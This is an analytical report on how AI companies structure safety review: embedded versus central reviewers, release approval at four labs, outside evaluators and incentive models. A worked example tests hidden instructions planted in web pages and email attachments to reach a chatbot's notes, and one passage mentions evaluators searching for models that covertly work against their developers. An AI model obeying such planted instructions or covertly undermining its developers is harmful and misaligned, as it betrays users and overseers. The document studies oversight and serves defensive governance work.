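The suspicion that companies move safety staff to please investors rests mainly on OpenAI. The company described the Preparedness changes as streamlining before its share listing, according to Engadget, and Sam Altman had told staff to cut "side quests". OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, which fits the pattern in the table. The listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). But moving people without dismissing them saves little money, and breaking up a risk team weeks after the Hugging Face attack could alarm investors as easily as please them. OpenAI had also dissolved Superalignment in 2024, well before it was preparing to list.

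### When nobody acts on the warnings

A separate unit can have all the advantages its defenders describe and still change nothing. In 2022, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tested Bing Image Creator, an image generator. The team found that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, it proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but even by that account, the team could only make suggestions.

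The Next Web, which criticized OpenAI's changes, conceded that a central team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes a separate team as a counterweight to people who want more capable models, but acknowledges that it may be called in too late. A company can also give a separate unit too few resources. Leike described Superalignment as "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

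A powerless safety unit may do harm if it reassures outsiders. Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating offices and policies that looked like compliance, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment whether or not they reduced discrimination. Kalev and her colleagues' results suggest that such offices sometimes have an effect. But a named safety team could mislead a board in the same way, which weakens the argument that having a separate unit makes a company easier to hold to account.

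Defenders of separate units reply that the remedy for all these failures is to give the unit more authority. A company can require product teams to consult the unit while they are still planning, guarantee its computing power, and make managers answer every finding in writing. This argument is convincing in the case of the Bing memo. Its writers already knew what the tool did and had proposed remedies, so they would have learned little more by joining the product team, and they still would have needed a way to make somebody respond.

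The case for a separate unit is less convincing for Superalignment, which already had a public promise of resources. The executives who want faster launches are often the people who would grant a unit its authority, and they can take it back. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's leaders chose to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a law that would let regulators block releases and training, an authority that a company couldn't withdraw when its priorities changed.

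Embedded safety staff depend on senior leaders as much as a central unit does, since a product manager will answer for harm only while those leaders insist on it. If they lose interest, a central unit has one advantage, because taking away its right to approve launches means changing a written rule, which many employees would notice. If a product manager stops inviting an embedded reviewer to planning meetings, the reviewer may be the only other person who knows. Publicity is weak protection, though, and it didn't bring back Microsoft's Ethics and Society team or OpenAI's Superalignment team.

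More authority also can't give a central reviewer the informal knowledge that embedded staff pick up, and it may make that knowledge harder to get. An engineer might tell a colleague over lunch that a filter was rushed, but he has a reason not to tell a reviewer who can stop his launch.

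## The case for dividing advice from approval

A company can try to get both the informal knowledge of embedded staff and the authority of a separate unit by having different people advise on safety and approve releases. Safety advisers would work inside product teams, while the people who approve releases would stay outside, with their own managers and budget.

Dividing the jobs also solves a problem that exists even when nobody pressures the reviewer. Suppose an adviser has spent six months on the note-keeping chatbot and recommended that it filter out medical details after collecting them. If she then decides whether the chatbot is safe to launch, she is judging her own advice. For much the same reason, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, barred accounting firms from designing a client's financial information systems while auditing its accounts. A central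 unit that both advises and approves has this problem too.

### The three lines model

Many companies outside the AI industry already divide risk work in a similar way, under the three lines model. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could use the model.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are also responsible for managing its risks. At a large technology company, these are the manager of each AI product and, above them, an executive such as the chief technology officer. At a research laboratory, the first line starts with the lead researcher on each project. The second line is specialists, usually under a chief risk officer, who help the first line manage risk but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks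 the work of both and reports to the board.

The board needs its own auditors because most of its members work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Schuett also expects the model to expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is a survey of 37 chief auditors in Germany, which covers only internal audit. It found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but a manager's perception is a weak measure of harm.

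Schuett's version also differs from the proposal to divide advice from approval. He would generally not make AI safety or ethics teams part of the second line, because they rarely see risk management as their job. He also describes the second line as challenging decisions without making them, so a legal team, for instance, belongs there only if it has no power to decide. People who want an outside approver are therefore adding a power that isn't in the model, and that power makes responsibility less clear. Critics of the model already complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Once an approver has signed, the product manager can treat any harm as the approver's responsibility, and the approver can reply that the manager built the product.

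### A disputed launch, step by step

Suppose the company allows instructions hidden in outside material to get into the chatbot's notes in no more than 1 attempt in 100. The tester embedded in the product team succeeds in 4 of 100 attempts. The engineers add a filter, and she succeeds in 1 of another 100. The product manager, who is responsible for the risk, asks for permission to launch.

A reviewer in a separate unit then objects that 100 attempts are too few, because if the true rate were still 3 in 100, the tester would see one success or none about one time in five. She also notes that the tester hid instructions only in web pages, although the chatbot reads email attachments too. At her request, the tester makes 500 attempts with web pages and 500 with attachments. Instructions hidden in web pages succeed 4 times, and those hidden in attachments succeed 27 times, a rate of 5.4 in 100.

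The embedded adviser suggests launching without attachments. The product manager refuses because the sales team has promised the feature to customers, so the reviewer withholds her sign-off. He takes the dispute to the chief executive, who can overrule her but must send written reasons to a board committee before the launch. The chief executive agrees to launch with attachments switched off.

Six months later, internal auditors examine 30 launches, including this one. They check whether the extra tests took place and whether the engineers kept to the condition. They find that an engineer switched attachments back on in the fifth week without a new review, and report this to the board's audit committee. They don't decide whether the company should have launched the chatbot.

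This procedure can fail even if everyone follows it. If the product manager had set the requirement himself, at 6 in 100, the reviewer would have had no rule to enforce. And if the chief executive overrules her every time, the committee will get written reasons, but the launches will still go ahead.

### Who approves releases at four companies

Microsoft has gone furthest towards dividing advice from approval. Its product groups have their own responsible-AI leads and "champions", who help colleagues apply the company's rules. The Office of Responsible AI writes those rules and oversees the review of sensitive uses. In 2025 its head, Natasha Crampton, worked in the legal and corporate affairs organisation under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, so she didn't report to anyone who ran a product. But Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which covers its most capable models, leaves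 the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates. The framework is subject to internal audit.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend delaying a model's release but can't impose a delay. ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models* described the original arrangement in December 2023, in which the group reviewed test reports and passed them to the company's leaders, who made the decision, and to the board, which could reverse it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive appoints the group's members, and he or someone he chooses decides whether to release a model. The power to impose a delay belongs to the board and its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

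At Anthropic, one executive holds much of the authority. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train or deploy models, and the officer was to tell the board if the company broke the policy. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also chief science officer. He was independent of the product managers but not of the research that produced the models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, which illustrates how easily a company can change a role it defined itself.

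Google DeepMind had two safety councils in 2025. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, while Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a council on extreme risks from AGI. Under the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework, Google can generally release a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability only after a governance body has accepted the case that it is safe. This amounts to sign-off for the most dangerous models. But the framework lists several councils that might give it without specifying which one must, and the laboratory's own executives chair both of DeepMind's councils. The documents describing these arrangements also predate Google's plan to move the responsibility team to global affairs.

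At all four companies, the people in management who make the final decisions include executives who are also responsible for the company's progress. OpenAI's board committee is the clearest exception, and some of its authority comes from state governments.

### Rules on structure

| Rule | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | A compliance function "independent from their operational functions" | Binding on very large online platforms and search engines |
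| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California (2025) | Safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of models | Formal commitments to the two attorneys general, by OpenAI alone |
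| California's SB 53 (2025) | No policy or contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain dangers | Binding on developers of the most capable models |
| White House accord (September 2026) | "Empower an internal team" to check that controls work | Voluntary |

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Instagram. It can therefore cover an AI feature inside Instagram, but it doesn't cover a company merely because it develops models. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve any decision to remove that person. These protections are stronger than those most AI safety staff have. But the article only lets the head of compliance warn the management body of a risk, not stop a feature.

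The EU code follows the three lines model closely. Under the code, a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the heads of research and product manage the risks, a different executive monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. In July 2026, OpenAI put research and safety under one vice president. Under the code's model arrangement, she could manage the risks, but a different executive would have to monitor them.

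OpenAI made its promises to government when it restructured in October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but isn't a member. No other safety body at these four companies has a comparable power backed by a promise to a government.

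SB 53 protects individual employees without prescribing any organizational structure. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Because coverage depends on an employee's work, moving her into a product team doesn't remove the protection, though giving her a different job might. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell their directors what employees have reported. The law doesn't require an outside audit, which is the subject of Illinois's SB 315.

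SB 53's list of people to whom employees may report includes California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate the problem, but not outside evaluators. This omission matters because two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with such evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

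Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. But the quoted passages don't require the internal team to be separate from the product groups, so a company could put it under the head of product. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document establishes no single testing method or common government-appointed auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, so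 a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Evaluators from outside

Companies have used outside evaluators for years, but on restrictive terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of the results (METR, 2026). That September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

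In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

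Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is harder to call independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture therefore has a version of the embedded reviewer's problem, because a harsh report could upset a valuable customer.

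OpenAI's November programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a defined task. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

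METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful actions), a narrower study than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its job is closer to an embedded adviser's than an auditor's.

thezvi argued that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and that none of the four projects addresses the main question for an evaluator, whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. On the day of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI replied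 that every major AI laboratory has faced the same challenge and that it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court hasn't tested the allegation, but checking it would be ordinary work for an internal auditor.

By late November, METR had employee-like access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to short pilot projects. Under the published terms, the evaluators can investigate and report but can't block a release. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start another project in early 2027, in which Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions.

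### Duplication, delay and missing information

The most obvious objection to dividing advice from approval is that two groups end up doing the same work. Schuett accepts that duplication can waste labour, but thinks companies should prefer too much coverage to gaps when a risk is catastrophic. But Microsoft, with nearly 2,500 reviews a year, would struggle to repeat every test.

A company could instead repeat the tests for one launch in ten, chosen at random. A product team that cut corners on five launches would then have a 41% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). That might be enough to deter a manager who would lose a bonus or a job if caught. But each bad launch would still have a 90% chance of not being retested, so the company would have to retest every model that could cause a catastrophe.

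An outside approver can also slow decisions down. If she first sees the product in its final week, the company has recreated the late check that OpenAI's Mark Chen wanted to get rid of. The company can reduce the delay by publishing its requirements early, so the embedded adviser can tell engineers at the start what the approver will ask for. This works less well for unforeseen dangers, like the attachments. Urgent repairs need a different rule, because a security fix that waits for approval leaves users exposed. The company could release such fixes first and review them afterwards, but managers would then have a reason to call more things urgent.

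The hardest problem is that approvers depend on the product team for information. Schuett reviews the criticism that risk staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. They may also lack the skill to challenge it, especially if the best testers all work in product teams. Outside evaluators are even more dependent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shared with METR.

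Direct access to training logs and test results would help an independent approver, but even complete results have the same limits for an approver as for everyone else. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves in other settings.

The embedded adviser may also know things that aren't in any record. Her place in the team doesn't help the approver if she passes on none of this, but if she has to pass on everything she hears, engineers will soon be as careful with her as they are with the approver. A workable compromise might be to list a few things she must always report, such as a skipped test or a disabled safeguard, and leave the rest to her judgement. For problems she can't safely raise with her own manager, *Frontier AI developers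 need an internal audit function* (2023), also by Schuett, suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

She would still have to be willing to use these channels against the manager who rates her work. The company could have someone outside the product team rate it, but then she would be only partly embedded in the team.

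## How deadlines, pay and promotion act on a safety reviewer

A product manager can weaken a safety review without asking anyone to be lenient. If he rates everyone on his team by whether the product ships on time, a reviewer who spends the last week before launch helping the engineers will get a better rating than one who spends it looking for problems. A reviewer who moved from a central safety unit may therefore do less reviewing, even if she cares about safety as much as she did there.

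Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this kind of conflict by modeling a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this could happen, and that a fixed salary could work better than a bonus. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention to whatever the employer can measure.

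At an AI company, everybody can see whether a product shipped on the promised date. The quality of a safety review is harder to measure, because a careful review and a careless one can both conclude that there are no serious problems, and nobody sees the harm that a good review prevents.

### A reviewer with two tasks

A simplified version of the model shows how a reward for one task can reduce effort on the other. The reviewer puts effort s into shipping and effort r into review, both at least zero. Each unit of shipping effort brings her b in pay and chances of promotion. Review earns her nothing, but her conscience makes each unit worth m to her. The strain of the work, which is subtracted from these benefits, is s²/2 + r²/2 + k·s·r. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort on a task more tiring than the one before. When k is positive, the last term makes each task more tiring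 the more she does of the other.

She chooses s and r to make this total as large as possible:

b·s + m·r − (s²/2 + r²/2 + k·s·r)

She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as it brought in. For shipping, this happens when b = s + k·r, and for review, when m = r + k·s. Putting s = b − k·r into the second equation gives m = r + k·b − k²·r, and therefore:

r = (m − k·b) / (1 − k²)

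The formula holds when both efforts are positive and k lies between −1 and 1. The table uses invented values, m = 0.4 and k = 0.5. In the first row the formula would make shipping effort negative, so s stays at zero and r equals m.

| Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping effort (s) | Review effort (r) | Influence she needs per unit of review to prevent as much harm as in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
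| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | No amount is enough |

If the first row describes a central reviewer and the fourth an embedded one, the embedded reviewer does a third as much reviewing. She can still prevent as much harm if each unit of her effort has three times the effect. That could happen if, for example, engineers fixed three in five of the problems she finds but only one in five of those a central reviewer sends them. But at b = 0.8 she does no reviewing, so her influence makes no difference.

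The result depends mostly on k being positive. If k were zero, the reviewer would put 0.4 into review whatever she earned from shipping. If k were negative, helping to build the product would make reviewing easier, as supporters of embedding say it does. With k = −0.25 and b = 0.6, her review effort rises to 0.59, above the central reviewer's. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that the case for rewarding teachers for test scores is stronger when the two kinds of teaching help each other. So the dispute over embedding is partly about whether a reviewer learns enough from working on the product to make up for the time it takes.

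The example also assumes that moving doesn't change her conscience. Ari Waldman's account of privacy staff, who learned to ask only for what product teams could accept, suggests that it might. If m fell from 0.4 to 0.3, she would stop reviewing at b = 0.6 instead of 0.8. A central reviewer's b may also be above zero, because she may own shares in the company or hope for a job in a product team.

In one version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effect is stronger than in this example. If a worker can switch effort freely between two tasks, any reward for the measured task draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

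A deadline can have the same effect as a bigger bonus. In a quiet month, a reviewer has time both to help the engineers and to run tests. In the week before launch, any hour she spends on one task is lost to the other, which amounts to a higher k. In the example with b = 0.6, she stops reviewing once k passes two thirds, even if her pay and conscience stay the same.

The manager may have little choice about the deadline. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that compete to reach trading opportunities first. Managing risk costs more when time is short, and a firm that stops doing it can move faster, which leaves its rivals even less time. Abandoning risk management may then be rational for each firm, even though the firms would do better collectively if they all kept it. If AI companies compete in the same way, a reviewer's deadline depends partly on how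 much reviewing other companies do, and changing whom she reports to will not affect that.

### What it costs to warn

A reviewer who has found a possible problem must still decide whether to mention it. In a simple model, she speaks up when the probability of harm, multiplied by how much that harm matters to her, is greater than what she would lose by speaking up. She might get a worse rating, miss a promotion or face a month of cold looks from colleagues.

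If the harm matters 20 to the reviewer and she loses 1 by giving a warning, in the same arbitrary units, she speaks up about any risk above 1/20, or 5%. If she loses 5, she speaks up only when the risk is above 25%. Out of ten launches that each have a 20% chance of going badly wrong, two will on average. A reviewer who loses 1 by warning would warn about all ten, while one who loses 5 would stay silent about all ten without having to lie.

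The calculation so far assumes that the company acts on every warning. If it acts on only some of them, the reviewer has less to gain from speaking, and her threshold becomes what she loses by speaking divided by the product of the harm and the chance of being heeded. A central reviewer who loses 1 by speaking, and whose warnings change the decision one time in five, has a threshold of 1/(20 × 0.2), which is again 25%. She stays silent as often as an embedded reviewer who loses 5 by speaking but whose manager always listens. As with review effort, an embedded reviewer's greater influence, if she really has it, can cancel out the greater pressure on her.

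### Agreeing with the boss

Managers can't easily measure a reviewer's work, so they have to rate it by judgement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that such ratings give workers a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions, even when the supervisors would prefer honesty.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, explains how this happens. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and asks an employee for a better one. He can't see how hard she works on it and will never learn the true answer, so he can only compare her estimate with his own and reward her if they are close. She then has a reason to spend her time finding out what he thinks.

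The note-keeping chatbot's product manager, for example, wants to know how often hidden instructions will get into the notes after launch, and the reviewer's tests suggest 4 times in 100. If she doesn't know what he expects, she may as well report 4, because that is also her best guess at his estimate. But if he has said over lunch that the figure is probably about 1, he may see a report of 4 as clumsy testing and a report of 2 as good work. She can get to 2 without inventing anything, by leaving out the hardest attacks.

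The main advantage of embedding a safety reviewer in a product team is that she hears things informally, such as a colleague saying over lunch that a filter was rushed. In the same conversations, she also learns what her manager would like to be true. A reviewer in a central safety unit hears less of that manager's opinions, but she has a reason to report alarming results if the head of her unit expects them.

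The blog post objects that a boss in Prendergast's theory should hide his opinion until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own bosses may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, a rule that managers must not give their opinions until the tests are finished would help, but many managers would have a reason to break it.

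Economists also disagree about whether the problem is unavoidable. Prendergast argued that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports. Their result matters less for a reviewer whose product manager rates her once a year, because that arrangement is much closer to the one Prendergast described.

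### Why opposed roles can help

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why an organisation might want different people to argue opposite sides, as lawyers do in court. They started from the difficulty of using pay to motivate one person to investigate both sides.

A company might ask a single analyst to look for reasons to launch a product and reasons to hold it back. If she finds good evidence on both sides, the company compromises, perhaps by launching to a few thousand users. It would make the same compromise if she found nothing, so an executive who judges her by the decision can't tell whether she was thorough or idle. If he instead rewards her only when the evidence leads to a full launch or a refusal, she has a reason to stop after her first discovery, because a second might support the other side and lead to a compromise.

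An executive who has two people review a launch can reward one if the company launches and the other if it holds back. Each keeps looking for evidence for their own side because it improves their chance of being rewarded, and the executive hears the best case for both.

The product manager at an AI company is already an advocate for launching. If the company puts the safety reviewer on the product manager's team and gives her a share of the credit for launches, the launch has two advocates, and nobody's career benefits from finding the case against it. A safety unit on a fixed salary has no reason to favour the launch, though it is closer to a neutral analyst than to an opposing advocate. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, found that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. A company might therefore get a determined search for problems by hiring people who already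 worry about AI, without paying them for each delay.

Having a product manager argue for release and a safety reviewer argue for caution works only if somebody impartial decides between them, and a chief executive who has promised investors a product by spring is a poor judge. Each side also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other. The product manager can do this more easily because the reviewer depends on his team for information. If the company rewarded the reviewer for delays, she would gain by objecting to harmless products.

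### When a manager can ignore an independent reviewer

Even a reviewer who has her own budget and can refuse a manager's proposals may have no effect on what the manager proposes. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar investigated this in *Financial Risk Management*, after risk managers had failed to restrain traders before the financial crisis.

In their model, a trader chooses between two investments with the same expected value, one riskier than the other. Public evidence indicates, usually correctly, which one will pay off. A risk manager learns how much of the bank's scarce capital the trader's choice would use, then approves or refuses it. The trader shares in any gains but loses nothing if the investment fails, so she prefers the riskier one. If the risk manager is independent, the trader knows he will often refuse an investment when the evidence is against it, so she may propose the other one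 instead. Much of his influence therefore comes before he refuses anything, which makes it hard to judge a reviewer by counting vetoes.

These figures are again invented. The evidence favours the safer investment and is right 70% of the time. The risk manager gets the same reward from either investment if it succeeds, and approves the safer one with probability 0.7 and the riskier one with probability 0.3. If the trader gets 1 from a successful safe investment and g from a successful risky one, choosing the safe one is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.49 to her and choosing the risky one is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × g = 0.09g. She ignores the evidence and chooses the risky one when g is more than about 5.4.

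| Who approves | How much more the risky investment must pay the trader before she ignores the evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3 times |
| A risk manager with the same reward from either investment | 5.4 times |
| A risk manager with twice the reward from the risky one (approval probability 0.6) | 2.7 times |

In the last row, the risk manager still has his title and his power to refuse, but the trader behaves almost as if he weren't there. A launch bonus could leave a safety reviewer in the same position. The middle row suggests that keeping the safety unit separate may not be enough, because even a risk manager with no stake in the risky investment fails if the investment pays the trader enough. A company that wants its safety unit to be effective may have to reduce what product managers gain from a successful launch, as well as protecting the reviewers' pay.

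Landier and colleagues also found that independence generally works less well for riskier investments, because the trader shares in the gains but not the losses. An independent reviewer may therefore find it hardest to restrain a product that could be either very profitable or very harmful.

A trader with a lot to gain can also offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a future job on the trading side. Similarly, a reviewer at an AI company who wants to become a product manager has a reason to avoid antagonizing product managers. Paying her a flat salary removes one conflict but can worsen this one, because in the model, such bargains become more likely as the trader's gains outgrow the risk manager's.

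The economists found that if the bank charges extra capital for investments that the evidence counts against, a high enough charge always realigns the trader's choices with the bank's interests. But the charge does little when the evidence is weak or the bank sets it too low, and the Swiss bank UBS admitted passing on its cheap funding to its businesses without adjusting for the type of business. An AI company could similarly require extra weeks of testing for any launch that its early results count against.

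*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009) offers some support for embedding safety staff in product teams. A manager who needs the effort of people with different preferences has a reason to choose projects on the evidence, because those people won't work as hard on a project they think is wrong. Engineers and safety staff inside a team can restrain a manager in this way without any formal power. If the manager goes ahead anyway, the company is left with a less motivated team.

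### Changing the incentives

These are all models rather than measurements. They fit the complaints about misaligned incentives that practitioners made to Rakova and her colleagues, and evidence from banks gives some idea of how large the effects are. The models also suggest several remedies, none of which requires a company to choose between embedding its reviewers and keeping them in a central unit.

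The most direct remedy is to take the reviewer off launch bonuses and have someone outside the product team rate her. In the two-task example, reducing b from 0.6 to 0.2 brings review effort back to 0.4, so the company doesn't have to remove her stake in shipping entirely. In their work on job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise found that an employer should give the tasks that are hard to measure to one worker, with weaker bonuses, and the easily measured tasks to another. The company could even forbid an embedded reviewer to do shipping work, though she would then learn less about the product and be less welcome in the team.

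Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates how neatly an employer can separate tasks. A reviewer who writes a filter to keep medical details out of the chatbot's notes, for example, is both reviewing and building the product. The outside rater also sees little of her daily work, and if he asks the product manager how she is doing, she again has an incentive to please the manager. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that firms respond to biased supervisors by making pay depend less on performance and by using bureaucratic rules to hand out rewards. They also found that checking supervisors' decisions directly can create more yes-men.

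A company can also reward findings that somebody later confirms. In the example, with b still at 0.6, an extra 0.2 for each unit of review would raise r from 0.13 back to 0.4. But the company can't see review effort, so it would have to pay for confirmed findings, which are easier to produce for some harms than for others. A second tester can confirm a hidden-instruction attack in an afternoon, but nobody can quickly confirm that users will become dependent on a chatbot after a year. A reviewer who needs confirmed findings therefore has a reason to work on the attacks. If confirmation means waiting for the harm to happen, the company also pays her nothing for the harms she prevents.

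The people who build the product need a reason to give bad news too. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, examined how a firm should pay someone who runs a project and learns early that it is likely to fail. The best contract pays him most if the project succeeds, less if he warns of failure, and least if it fails without a warning. But if the firm responds to a warning by cancelling the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so the warning can hide poor work. To keep him working hard, the firm may do better to promise not to cancel some projects it expects to lose money on.

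That promise would be hard to defend when the loss includes harm to the public, since the company could have to release a product it believes is dangerous. However, Levitt and Snyder also found that warnings cost the firm nothing extra when its response doesn't affect how the project turns out. A company could therefore first have a second team repeat the tests, and cancel only if the results confirm the problem.

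Protected escalation reduces the personal harm a reviewer expects from giving a warning. If an anonymous channel or a rule against retaliation cut that harm from 5 to 1, she would speak up about risks of 5% rather than 25%. But a company can enforce a ban on dismissing her more easily than a ban on leaving her out of meetings, and in a small team an anonymous report may have only one plausible author.

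More warnings also mean more false alarms. If a reviewer warns of a 5% risk and her estimate is right, the harm won't occur 19 times in 20, even if the company does nothing. Executives who don't expect this may conclude that she worries too much. If they start to act on only one warning in five, her threshold for warning them goes back up to 25%, even though the consequences for her of speaking up are no worse than before.

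## Do safety staff have more influence inside product teams?

An embedded safety reviewer who spends less time reviewing than a central one can still prevent as much harm if her colleagues act on more of what she finds. Nobody has measured whether they do. The closest evidence, from interviews with people who do this work, suggests that being near a product team helps them find problems more than it helps them get those problems fixed.

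### Who the researchers interviewed

Three studies are most relevant to influence. Rakova and colleagues interviewed lawyers, policy staff and product managers as well as engineers. Of their 26 interviewees, 14 worked on responsible AI by themselves rather than in a team, and 11 did at least some of that work voluntarily, outside their official jobs. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, spoke mostly to current and former ethics workers, but also to four machine learning workers who didn't focus on ethics. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, chose people who had worked on the ethics of actual products and excluded those who only did research.

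| Study | Date of interviews | People | Organisations | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 | 19 | Contacts and their referrals |
| Ali and colleagues | Not stated (related fieldwork in 2022) | 25 | Not stated | Messages to more than 150 people, and referrals |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 | 8 | LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals |

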